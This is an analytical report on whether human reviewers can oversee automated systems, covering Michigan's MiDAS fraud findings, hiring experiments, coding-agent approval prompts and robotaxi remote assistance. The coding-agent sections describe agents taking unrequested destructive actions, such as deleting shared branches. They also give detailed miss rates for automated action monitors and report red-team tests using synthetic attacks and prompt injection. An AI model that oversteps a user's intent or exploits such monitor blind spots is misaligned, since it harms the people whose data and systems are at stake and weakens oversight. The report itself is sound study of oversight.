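Michigan's records allow a rough comparison between decisions a computer made alone and decisions in which staff took part. From October 2013 to August 2015, its Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, describes how it worked. MiDAS compared claims with employers' wage records and sent a questionnaire to anyone whose records didn't match. People had 10 days to answer online or 14 by post. If they didn't, the agency's rules treated this as proof of deliberate fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same result, even if the person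 wrote that the mistake was unintentional. MiDAS then demanded repayment and a penalty, and could later seize tax refunds and part of a person's wages.

Patti Jo Cahoo said she never saw the questionnaire in her online account. The agency told her to repay $7,095 in benefits and added a $28,380 penalty.

After a lawsuit and pressure from Congress, the state reviewed its fraud findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017), in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, reported on 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85% of these. The computer had flagged the other 22,589 and referred them to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44% of those. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. The 93% error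 rate often cited for MiDAS comes from an earlier, partial review that Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) covered.

So the findings were wrong about half as often when an investigator took part, but the investigators may not be the reason. The agency did not choose at random which cases to refer to them. The review also covered only cases that ended in a fraud finding, so it left out the errors that a catch rate counts, which are the cases where an investigator cleared the person.

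Suppose the computer was wrong about 85 of every 100 people it referred to investigators, as it was in the cases it decided alone. If the investigators confirmed all 15 correct accusations and 44% of their findings were wrong, they must have confirmed about 12 false accusations and stopped the other 73, a catch rate of 86%. But if the referred cases had stronger evidence from the start and only 44% were wrong, investigators who approved everything would have the same 44% error rate and a catch rate of zero. To distinguish between these possibilities, an agency has to record the accusations its reviewers stop as well as those they approve.

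It also has to record whether a person decided at all. In the case of another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings, but the log showed the computer's label, "batch", beside each step of the decision. The steps took a few seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

The reasons for the reversals are more informative than the rate. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017), in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, reported them partway through its review of the cases with staff involvement, when it had reversed 6,872 of 14,454. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned $500 every week, including the weeks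 without work. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. An investigator who followed it would have reached the same wrong answer however long they spent on the case.

Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency contacted the claimant and learned something new. Those are the errors that more staff would most plausibly have prevented. In a further 7.5%, the information had arrived after the original decision and was already in the file, and in 5% there had been no overpayment.

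The court's account explains why adding a human reviewer might change so little. Staff who decided cases used the same decision rules as MiDAS, so a claimant's silence counted as fraud in either case. The agency's consultants had also urged it to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh. They recommended that examiners need a manager's approval to disagree with the system. If adopted, this rule would have made it harder for examiners to correct the system than to agree with it.

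Michigan ended the automated findings in August 2015. Since then, trained staff have investigated and decided every fraud case, contacting the claimant or employer when they need more information, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). The state also passed a law against fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer. It began refunding more than $20.8 million, and a court gave final approval to a separate $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

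Human review also causes harm when there are too few reviewers. Michigan Capitol Confidential, a news site run by a think tank, reports a state audit that found about 800,000 open fraud investigations in December 2022. The agency had made no payments in nearly 80% of them. The pandemic had brought a flood of claims, so the new rules on human review may not have caused the backlog. Still, 200 investigators who each closed 20 cases a day would need 200 working days to clear it. Limiting how many suspected cases the software could flag each week would have kept the queue shorter, but some real fraud would have gone unexamined.

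### Hiring and lending experiments

Experiments can avoid the problem of who gets referred to whom, because researchers randomly assign the advice each person receives. The largest experiment on biased recommendations to professionals is the European Commission study that the EDPS cites in its paper on human oversight. According to *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, the researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants", who added up numbers for five minutes to represent a job and decided how much of a loan to pay back.

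The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans. The "fair" models ignored both traits. Finally, 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI advice, a third had advice from a fair model and a third had advice from a generic one. The researchers told those who received advice which kind of model it came from, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if an applicant they had chosen had performed well.

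The professionals followed the fair and discriminatory models equally often, but followed neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by just following its recommendations.

Even this weak influence changed who got the job or the loan. Participants favoured women over men without AI, showed no gender gap with the fair model, and favoured men with the generic model. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair model did not remove bias by nationality. How women fared therefore depended on which model the researchers supplied, even though a person made every decision and had received a warning.

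The stakes were a few euros and applicants were reduced to six traits, so the task was very different from real recruitment. Participants interviewed later said they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

A more recent experiment at the University of Washington found much stronger compliance. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Four of the five candidates were equally qualified. TechRepublic reported the main result under the title *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. The candidates may explain some of the difference from the Commission's study, because following the AI seems harmless when four people are equally qualified, whereas the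 European professionals had real differences to weigh. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their own unconscious associations. Because compliance differed so much between the studies, an employer can't safely assume that a rate from someone else's experiment applies to its own staff.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments and compares people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect. The losses were in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed more benefit. The combination tended to beat both when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance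 when the AI was better.

This result is discouraging for oversight, since reviewers mostly make decisions and AI systems keep improving. But average accuracy is an incomplete measure, because some errors do more harm than others. A reviewer who wrongly overturns two good decisions for every bad one they stop lowers the average, but may still be worth having if the bad one would have put an innocent person in prison. The result is better read as a reason to test each arrangement than as a reason to do without human reviewers.

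### When reviewers did help

Green's review also includes a success, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of the wrong risk scores their screening tool produced. One plausible reason is that they had other information about the family and did not need to rely on the score. The independent reviewer who read van Terheyden's file also used information about the individual case, unlike the doctors who signed batches of denials.

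Changing the order of work can also help. Green cites experiments in which people and algorithms performed better together when people made a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. This takes longer, because the reviewer has to do the task and then compare answers. If the time per case rose from two minutes to four, a team would check half as many cases a day. A rule that counted only completed reviews would penalise an agency for the improvement.

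### Too little time, too little information, no reason to disagree

A reviewer can fail to stop an error because they lack the time to look, don't recognize the error, or find it easier or safer to let it pass. Hiring more staff can solve only the lack of time.

Cigna's doctors could not have read files in 1.2 seconds each. But a hundred more doctors might not have helped much if the company had kept showing each one a monthly count of cases cleared. Michigan's investigators had quarterly wage data when they needed weekly data, and they worked under rules that produced the wrong answer. The professionals in the Commission's experiment knew that the generic model might discriminate, but they received no reward for fairness and tended to put their employer's interests first.

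An agency could run a small trial to find out why its reviewers let errors through. It would give a few hundred old cases with known errors to two groups of reviewers, one with the usual time and one with three times as long. If the extra time raises the share of errors caught from 30% to 80%, the agency needs more reviewers or fewer cases. If the share stays at 30%, the reviewers probably lack skill or information, and the next step is to try training or fuller case files. The agency could also ask reviewers to note privately whether they think each output is right before they enter the official decision. Reviewers who privately note an error but officially approve the output need protection or different targets.

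When a system's permissions depend on oversight capacity, a fall in the catch rate is therefore a good reason to narrow them, whatever the cause. Hiring more reviewers is a good reason to widen them again only if the catch rate fell because reviewers had too little time. Otherwise the agency should have to show that the catch rate has recovered.

### Could a capacity rule legitimise a bad system?

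Green anticipates an objection that applies to any scheme for improving oversight. Even reviewers who corrected every error could not fix a system that is unjust when it works as intended. Better oversight might even protect such a system by making it harder for critics to argue against using it at all. A police force could announce that its officers catch 95% of false facial recognition matches, and many people would take that as an answer to whether the police should be scanning crowds.

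Part of the reply is to ask first, as Green does, whether a use is acceptable at all. Reviewers' performance can then only limit a use that has already passed that test, so in principle a capacity rule gives no support to a system that should not exist. This distinction may well get lost in public debate, and Green is right to worry about that.

Published figures can also help an agency's critics, however. An agency can claim for years that a human is involved in every decision without anyone being able to contradict it, but a high error rate is harder to dismiss. When Michigan's first review showed that 93% of the findings it had checked were wrong, Sander Levin, a member of Congress, called for a review of every case, and the state eventually carried one out. A low catch rate could be just as useful to critics if the agency has to publish it.

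A more serious difficulty is that an agency may use its own rules to decide what counts as an error. If Michigan's agency had planted mistakes in its investigators' work in 2014, it would probably have marked the answers by those rules. An investigator who averaged wages over the quarter would have scored full marks, and the agency could have shown excellent oversight of a system that was accusing thousands of innocent people. The correct answers need to come from outside the agency, for example from judges or independent medical reviewers. Michigan had such a source in its administrative law judges. In the year to September 2016, they reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions that came before them, though they often heard facts that the agency had not.

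Catch rates could also become another way to blame junior staff. A reviewer with thirty seconds per case will miss many errors, and ranking reviewers by their scores would make that look like a personal failing. If the permission belongs to the agency or the insurer, a poor score should reduce the organisation's freedom to use the system, because its managers set the caseload and chose the software.

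## Approval prompts in coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out software tasks by using tools as well as writing code. If a developer asks it to fix a bug, it might read the project's files, edit several of them, install a missing package and run the tests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys by the website Stack Overflow in which 31% of developers used such agents in 2025 and 59% did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. The developer who set the task usually has to review the agent's actions while trying to get their own work done.

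Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has measured how often people stop a coding agent from taking a dangerous action. It published the results when it changed what its own agent may do without asking.

### What a permission prompt asks

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code can read files freely, but it asks before most actions that would edit a file, run a command or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The developer sees the proposed action and approves or rejects it.

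Some approval decisions are easy, but others depend on things the prompt doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs a setup script. Anyone who approves the command also approves whatever code is inside the script. Human review was part of the problem in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to their files (some reports involved both).

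Checking the finished code is no substitute for checking actions before approving them, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't. Perhaps the heaviest users hear about more incidents and click through more prompts. The respondents were volunteers from social media and a paid survey site, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

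### How the automated check works

In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default. In this mode a second AI model reviews actions instead of the developer. By 12 November auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Claude Code first applies any rules the developer has set, such as a ban on a particular command. It then lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project without a check, and sends almost everything else to the second model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this model's check as having two stages. The model first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reasons at more length and often allows the action after all.

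On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions that were blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

The model receives the user's request and the agent's proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence whether it approves the action.

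When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the developer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, and auto mode resumes once the developer approves an action. When the agent runs unattended, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues.

OpenAI released a similar check for its Codex agent in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode. In its example of 10,000 actions, 720 would have interrupted the user. The automated reviewer approved 713 of these and denied seven. The agent found a safer route for four and asked a person about the other three.

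OpenAI's documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the agent's technical limits stay the same. But the swap widens permitted autonomy considerably, because far fewer actions need a person's approval.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the main experiment behind the change, a planted-error test with one error per person. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

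The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. With so many testers, the human figure would probably vary by chance by only about two percentage points either way.

Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that people had approved, while people refused six that the check had allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

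| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding the person to the automated check therefore raises the number of commands caught from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands it allowed, but they caught six. The commands that got past the check were therefore also harder than average for people, which is a positive covariance in Ghanem's formula. Both reviewers missed 10.4% of the commands, while independent reviewers would be expected to both miss 9.5%.

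A company that ran the check and also had people approve every command would gain very little from the approvals, at least with prompts like these. But the six extra catches came from people who faced a stream of routine prompts. People who saw only a few doubtful cases, each with an explanation, might add more.

### Approval fatigue

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's refusal rate stayed flat. This decline among testers is approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts after seeing enough harmless ones. It resembles the vigilance decrement, although here the person has to respond to every prompt.

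Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it didn't, the people who had got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. Fatigue explains only part of the result, since even fresh testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. A limit of 50 prompts per person per session would therefore not prevent most of these approvals.

Real users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. This high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless, and OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of what it reviews. Better evidence comes from how people avoid prompts altogether. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive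 sessions started with the checks off.

Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were in a hurry. A system that widened an agent's permissions because its user always says yes could therefore be responding to habit, tiredness or deadlines rather than trust.

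Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown before work starts, compared with 3% of individual actions. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since a developer may reject a good plan just to change a detail. But developers can also check a plan against what they wanted done, and they see far fewer plans than prompts about single commands, which number in the dozens or hundreds. The content of prompts seems to matter as well as their frequency. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that the most common type of prompt, a raw command on one line, also gives the least information.

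This complicates measuring oversight capacity. The 13.6% catch rate applies only to these testers answering this kind of question, and the same people might do much better with a different kind. A company could therefore raise its oversight capacity by redesigning its prompts, without hiring or training anyone.

### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and separately rated how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Unrequested harm rated 7 or higher occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

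These are percentages of sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. Suppose the systems flag 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto mode sessions. Auto mode would then look slightly worse, with flagged serious unrequested harm in 7.2 of every 100,000 sessions, compared with 6.3 for manual sessions. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the flagging rates, so readers can't rule this out.

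Users also choose their mode. In *Running auto mode in production*, a set of customer interviews for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode for work on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm because more of them involve something valuable. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but adds little support for it.

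### How much the experiment can support

Anthropic tested its own product and benefits if customers let it run for longer. It reports that, among business customers who adopted Claude Code, auto mode users submit about 25% more code changes. The testers worked on an artificial project, with no database of their own at risk. Developers protecting their employer's data might check prompts more carefully, although people who know they are being evaluated also tend to take more care than usual.

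The danger was also a single, obvious command. This makes the human result more worrying, because people missed something they should have recognised, and it probably makes the automated check look better than it would on harder cases. Real overreach often looks like sensible problem-solving. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old copies of the code. The agent began deleting copies on a shared server, when the user may have meant only those on their own machine.

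Independent researchers have tested the check on harder cases, where it did much worse. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used deliberately ambiguous requests and found far more misses than Anthropic had reported. They attribute the gap to the different kind of work and don't think it contradicts Anthropic's figures. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, compared several approval systems, including auto mode running with other companies' models. Checks that read only the text of a command tended to miss harm that the text didn't reveal. A person looking at a one-line prompt has the same problem. A system that first ran each command in an isolated copy of the project, and then judged its effects, did much better than the text-only checks.

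Two other firms tested auto mode on Anthropic's behalf. Apollo Research attacked the check with synthetic cases. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried prompt injection, hiding malicious instructions in material the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the check is safer than constant approval prompts. But he notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results.

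There is good evidence that people who answer a stream of command prompts catch very little. The evidence on how much the automated check catches is weaker, because that depends heavily on the type of danger. A permission based on the 89% figure would give too much autonomy to an agent that mostly receives vague requests.

### More code than people can read

Developers also have to review the code itself, and there is much more of it. Claude writes about 90% of Anthropic's code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), which covers the company's stock market filing. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) reports a 45-fold increase in output per engineer since 2024. The Next Web's earlier *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that a typical engineer merged eight times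 as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The 45-fold and eightfold figures may not measure the same thing.

Even an eightfold increase is a lot for reviewers. If an engineer spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024, reading eight times as much at the same depth would take the whole working day. Reading 45 times as much would be impossible, since it would take 45 hours a day.

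Other companies show signs of the same strain. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites data from the analytics firm Faros AI on 22,000 developers. As their teams moved from low to high use of AI, the median review took more than five times as long, and the number of changes merged without any review rose by 31.3%. Osmani thinks unread code became normal, even in disciplined teams, because reviewers couldn't keep up, not because anyone decided to stop reviewing. Osmani also warns that Faros sells products in this market.

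These figures fit Naito's inequality between review load and reviewer time. A permission tied to review capacity would limit how much code the agent could submit. At these companies, the volume of code rose first, and reviews then became less thorough.

### How agents wear down their overseers

Breaks and shorter queues might help a tired reviewer, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents also gradually erodes the skills that oversight requires.

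The process starts with overload, because a user has to pursue their own goal while following the agent's plans, tools and results, which appear faster than anyone can read them. So they fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting the agent's plan or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. As the agent does more of the work, the user gets less practice and knows less about the project, so they are poorly prepared to step in when something unusual goes wrong. Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an "irony of automation", in which operators become less able to take over as the system becomes more capable.

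Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they do not claim to have observed the whole loop. Companies often train and evaluate AI systems on signals such as user approval. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training may favour agents that produce them, and the next agent will be harder to oversee.

Much of their evidence comes from older forms of automation, short studies and users' own accounts, so it doesn't establish how fast developers lose these skills. Some usage data also suggest a change in how people supervise, not only a decline. In records from millions of Claude Code sessions that Wu and colleagues cite, experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have stopped reading every command and started watching for signs of trouble.

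Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent needs permission to act partway through a long plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Better explanations would help, but a tired reader may not study them. These arguments are reasonable, but only studies that follow the same developers over years could show whether people adapt.

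They recommend that reviewers write down their own view before seeing the agent's, check related actions together, rotate between tasks and regularly work without AI. Employers should not assign approval to anyone who benefits from approving the agent's actions, which would rule out many developers who supervise their own agents. Employers could also plant errors and give reviewers who miss one a break, a different task or more training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to game the scores.

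A capacity-linked permission would also restrict the agent when reviewers miss too much. But if Mitchell and colleagues are right, a team that does well in a test and earns more autonomy for its agent may do worse a year later because it gets less practice. This is another reason to retest reviewers regularly, as Spatola recommends.

### Should an automated check count as oversight capacity?

Anthropic measured how well people oversee its agent, found that they do it badly, and let the agent do more without them. A rule that based the agent's autonomy only on human oversight capacity would have required Anthropic to let it do less. Whether the decision was reasonable depends on whether an automated check can also count as oversight capacity.

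The argument for counting the automated check toward oversight capacity is that people whose files are at risk care whether a dangerous command is stopped, not who or what stops it. Out of 1,000 dangerous commands like those in the experiment, people would let 864 through and the automated check would let 110 through. An agent under the automated check could therefore attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before more got through than under manual approval. But Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions, and if that led to nine times as many dangerous attempts, it would cancel the gain.

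Requiring human approval also wouldn't bring back careful review, since many users had already switched the prompts off. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every step of a long task, and it lists AI-assisted oversight as one alternative. It also proposes relaxing approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. That ties permission to the agent's record, but an agent can have a good record while its reviewers are getting worse at reviewing.

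One objection is that the agent and the check may share blind spots. By default the check runs on Claude Sonnet 5, so Anthropic trained both. Hiding the agent's explanations stops them from swaying the check, but both models could still misread a request in the same way. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. The experiment can't show how often the two models make the same mistake, because the dangerous commands were planted rather than produced by the agent's own mistakes. OpenAI's researchers also warn that their check won't protect against a model that deliberately hides what it is doing.

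This objection is a reason to involve people where they have information the check lacks. Only the user knows what they meant by "clean up old branches". A short question about whether to delete the shared copies would probably get a better answer than the fortieth request to approve a command.

Another objection is about accountability. The Gusto engineer who checks sensitive work by hand told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens". Under auto mode, a developer may have to answer for a command they never saw, much as the Detroit detective took the blame for a system that the department's leaders had chosen. Software cannot take over that responsibility, but a regulator could still give a company credit for an automated check, provided the company answers for what the check misses.

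Anthropic built the check, commissioned the experiment that tested it and published the score. The company can also change the model behind the check from its own servers, so a score from August may not apply in December. Apollo kept one set of attacks secret from Anthropic and used them to retest the strengthened check, which suggests a better arrangement. An outside tester could do the same after every major change, and include ambiguous requests and hidden effects as well as obvious dangers.

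Human capacity still matters even if the automated check counts. When the check has blocked too many actions, Claude Code hands the decision back to a user much like the testers, who missed most of the dangerous commands in the experiment. The user may do better than they did, because prompts are now rarer and one that follows several blocks is itself a warning. The experiment did not test this situation, in which auto mode relies on people most.

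Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. A capacity rule could build on this recommendation by counting the automated check as oversight only for actions that are easy to undo. If a team has two engineers who can each properly review ten changes to live systems a day, its agents could make at most twenty such changes a day, however many routine commands the check approves.

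## Robotaxis: staffing ratios, response times and fleet permits

A robotaxi is a driverless taxi. When it can't resolve a situation, such as a police officer waving traffic into a side street, it can send a request to a person in an office, who looks at the scene and replies. More cars produce more requests, so the number of cars a company can safely run depends partly on how many people are on duty to answer. Guidelines from China's transport ministry set a minimum number of staff per car. California sets a deadline for answering emergency officials and lets its regulator shrink a company's fleet.

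Delay matters more here than in the previous cases, where, for example, a coding agent waiting for approval only loses time. A robotaxi waiting in the middle of a junction blocks the traffic behind it, possibly including an ambulance.

### Advice to a car that drives itself

Remote assistance means advising a car that keeps driving itself. Under California's rules, a remote assistant may give the car information, change its goals or tell it to come to a safe stop, while a remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for state legislators. *Express Terms*, a draft of the rules from the California Department of Motor Vehicles, lists braking, steering, acceleration and changing gear as examples of remote driving.

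*China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* (Wong) describes remote assistance at the Chinese company Pony.ai. If a traffic officer is turning vehicles away from a closed road, an assistant looks at the scene and suggests another route. The car's software then plans and carries out the manoeuvre. New assistants train for about a month and then usually spend six months supervised by an experienced colleague.

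Waymo, the leading US operator, works in a similar way. According to its *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo's assistants answer requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously, and the car's software can use or reject their advice. Tesla also allows remote driving at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven US companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

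Remote driving is more sensitive to network delay than remote assistance, where the car keeps control while it waits. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 50 km/h travels about four metres in that time. Nobody has established a similar threshold for remote assistance.

How many cars one person can handle depends largely on the job. A remote driver can drive only one car at a time. Someone who watches cars continuously can perhaps follow a handful, and someone who only answers requests can serve dozens, as long as few cars need help at once. Answering requests also avoids the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention during long monitoring. But it assumes that the car will detect when it needs help, which the EDPS lists among twelve mistaken assumptions.

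### China: one remote officer for every three cars

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) set staffing requirements by vehicle type and level of automation. Self-driving buses, and taxis that can drive themselves only under certain conditions, need a driver or safety officer on board. "Fully autonomous" taxis may use remote safety officers instead, but only in designated areas, with the city government's approval and if safety is assured. The operator must then have at least one remote officer for every three vehicles.

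This combines a risk tier with a capacity limit. The level of automation determines whether a company may take the officer out of the car, and the number of officers limits how many cars it can run. A company with 200 officers on duty could run 600 cars. If 20 of them called in sick, under a strict reading 60 cars would have to stay in the depot.

Under the guidelines, an officer should be able to take control of a car in a critical situation, and must receive more training whenever the driving software changes. 交通运输部科学研究院's *自动驾驶出租汽车示范应用远程安全员操作规范编制说明* (2025), a note by the transport ministry's research institute on a draft industry standard, describes the officers' duties in more detail. Before each shift, officers would take an alcohol test and check their console, the network and the cars. During normal operation, they would watch the cars and the surrounding traffic. If something went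 wrong, they would report it and, depending on how serious it was, take over the driving or have the car pull over.

Three cars may be a reasonable number for someone with that job, although the vigilance decrement would still be a problem. The ratio fits Pony.ai's assistants less well, since they never control a car directly. A rule that sets a staffing ratio has to specify what the staff do, or companies will count different jobs as the same.

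The national guidelines let local transport authorities set stricter requirements but have no provision for looser ones. Shenzhen's revised law on self-driving cars, which took effect on 1 July 2026, sets no staffing ratio (深圳市人民政府, 2026). Instead, it limits cars without a driver to areas and roads that the traffic police designate, and leaves the conditions for commercial service to the city's transport department. A ratio could still apply in Shenzhen through the department's rules or the national guidelines.

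Wong reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that there are now six vehicles per remote worker and could be 26 by 2035. This suggests that the industry expects to need far fewer remote workers per car than the ministry required in 2023. The estimate is not specific to China, so it doesn't show that Chinese cities have relaxed the limit of three vehicles per worker.

### California: thirty seconds to answer, and power to cut the fleet

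California improvised a fleet limit before it had rules for one. In August 2023, Cruise robotaxis blocked emergency responders and stalled at junctions, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal options were to suspend or revoke Cruise's permit, so it persuaded the company to halve its fleet. That October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver had knocked the person into its path. Cruise then lost its driverless permits amid claims that it had misrepresented the crash.

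On 28 April 2026, California adopted rules that let the DMV restrict a company's operations without shutting it down. The DMV can reduce the number of cars the company runs each day in an area, restrict its hours, roads or weather conditions, or require a person in the car. To have a restriction lifted, the company must submit data showing how it has dealt with the problem. This is close to a capacity-linked permission, but the DMV acts on public safety in general, and the California Assembly's account describes no rule that automatically shrinks the fleet when oversight gets worse.

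The rules also set response times. Since 1 July 2026, a company must have a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials whenever its cars are on public roads, and someone who knows the car's situation must answer within 30 seconds. An official beside the car must be able to reach remote staff through its voice link just as quickly. Officials can also declare an area off limits during an emergency, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of the message, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

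These deadlines apply to messages from emergency officials, not to cars' requests to remote assistants. The Assembly's overview also mentions no minimum number of assistants per car. Companies must describe their remote support in the plan they prepare for first responders, and those that use remote driving must explain how they assign remote drivers to be available. Remote drivers and assistants need training and a valid driving licence, which can be foreign.

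Companies with a testing or commercial permit must also report when a car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to drive it away or retrieve it. The report must include how long the car stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's cars stopped at once. Before this, the DMV learned of such incidents only from social media and the news.

### The San Francisco blackout

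On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across much of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes also request confirmation from a remote assistant before they proceed. This had worked in smaller outages, but on that day the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and their requests arrived faster than assistants could answer them. Some cars stood in traffic while they waited, which made the congestion worse.

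According to the Assembly, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, or roughly once for every four dark signals they crossed. Some stops may have had causes other than dark signals, such as gridlock. A summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably means stops, since Waymo ran only hundreds of cars in the city, according to Fortune.

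In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car in person. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted the company's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

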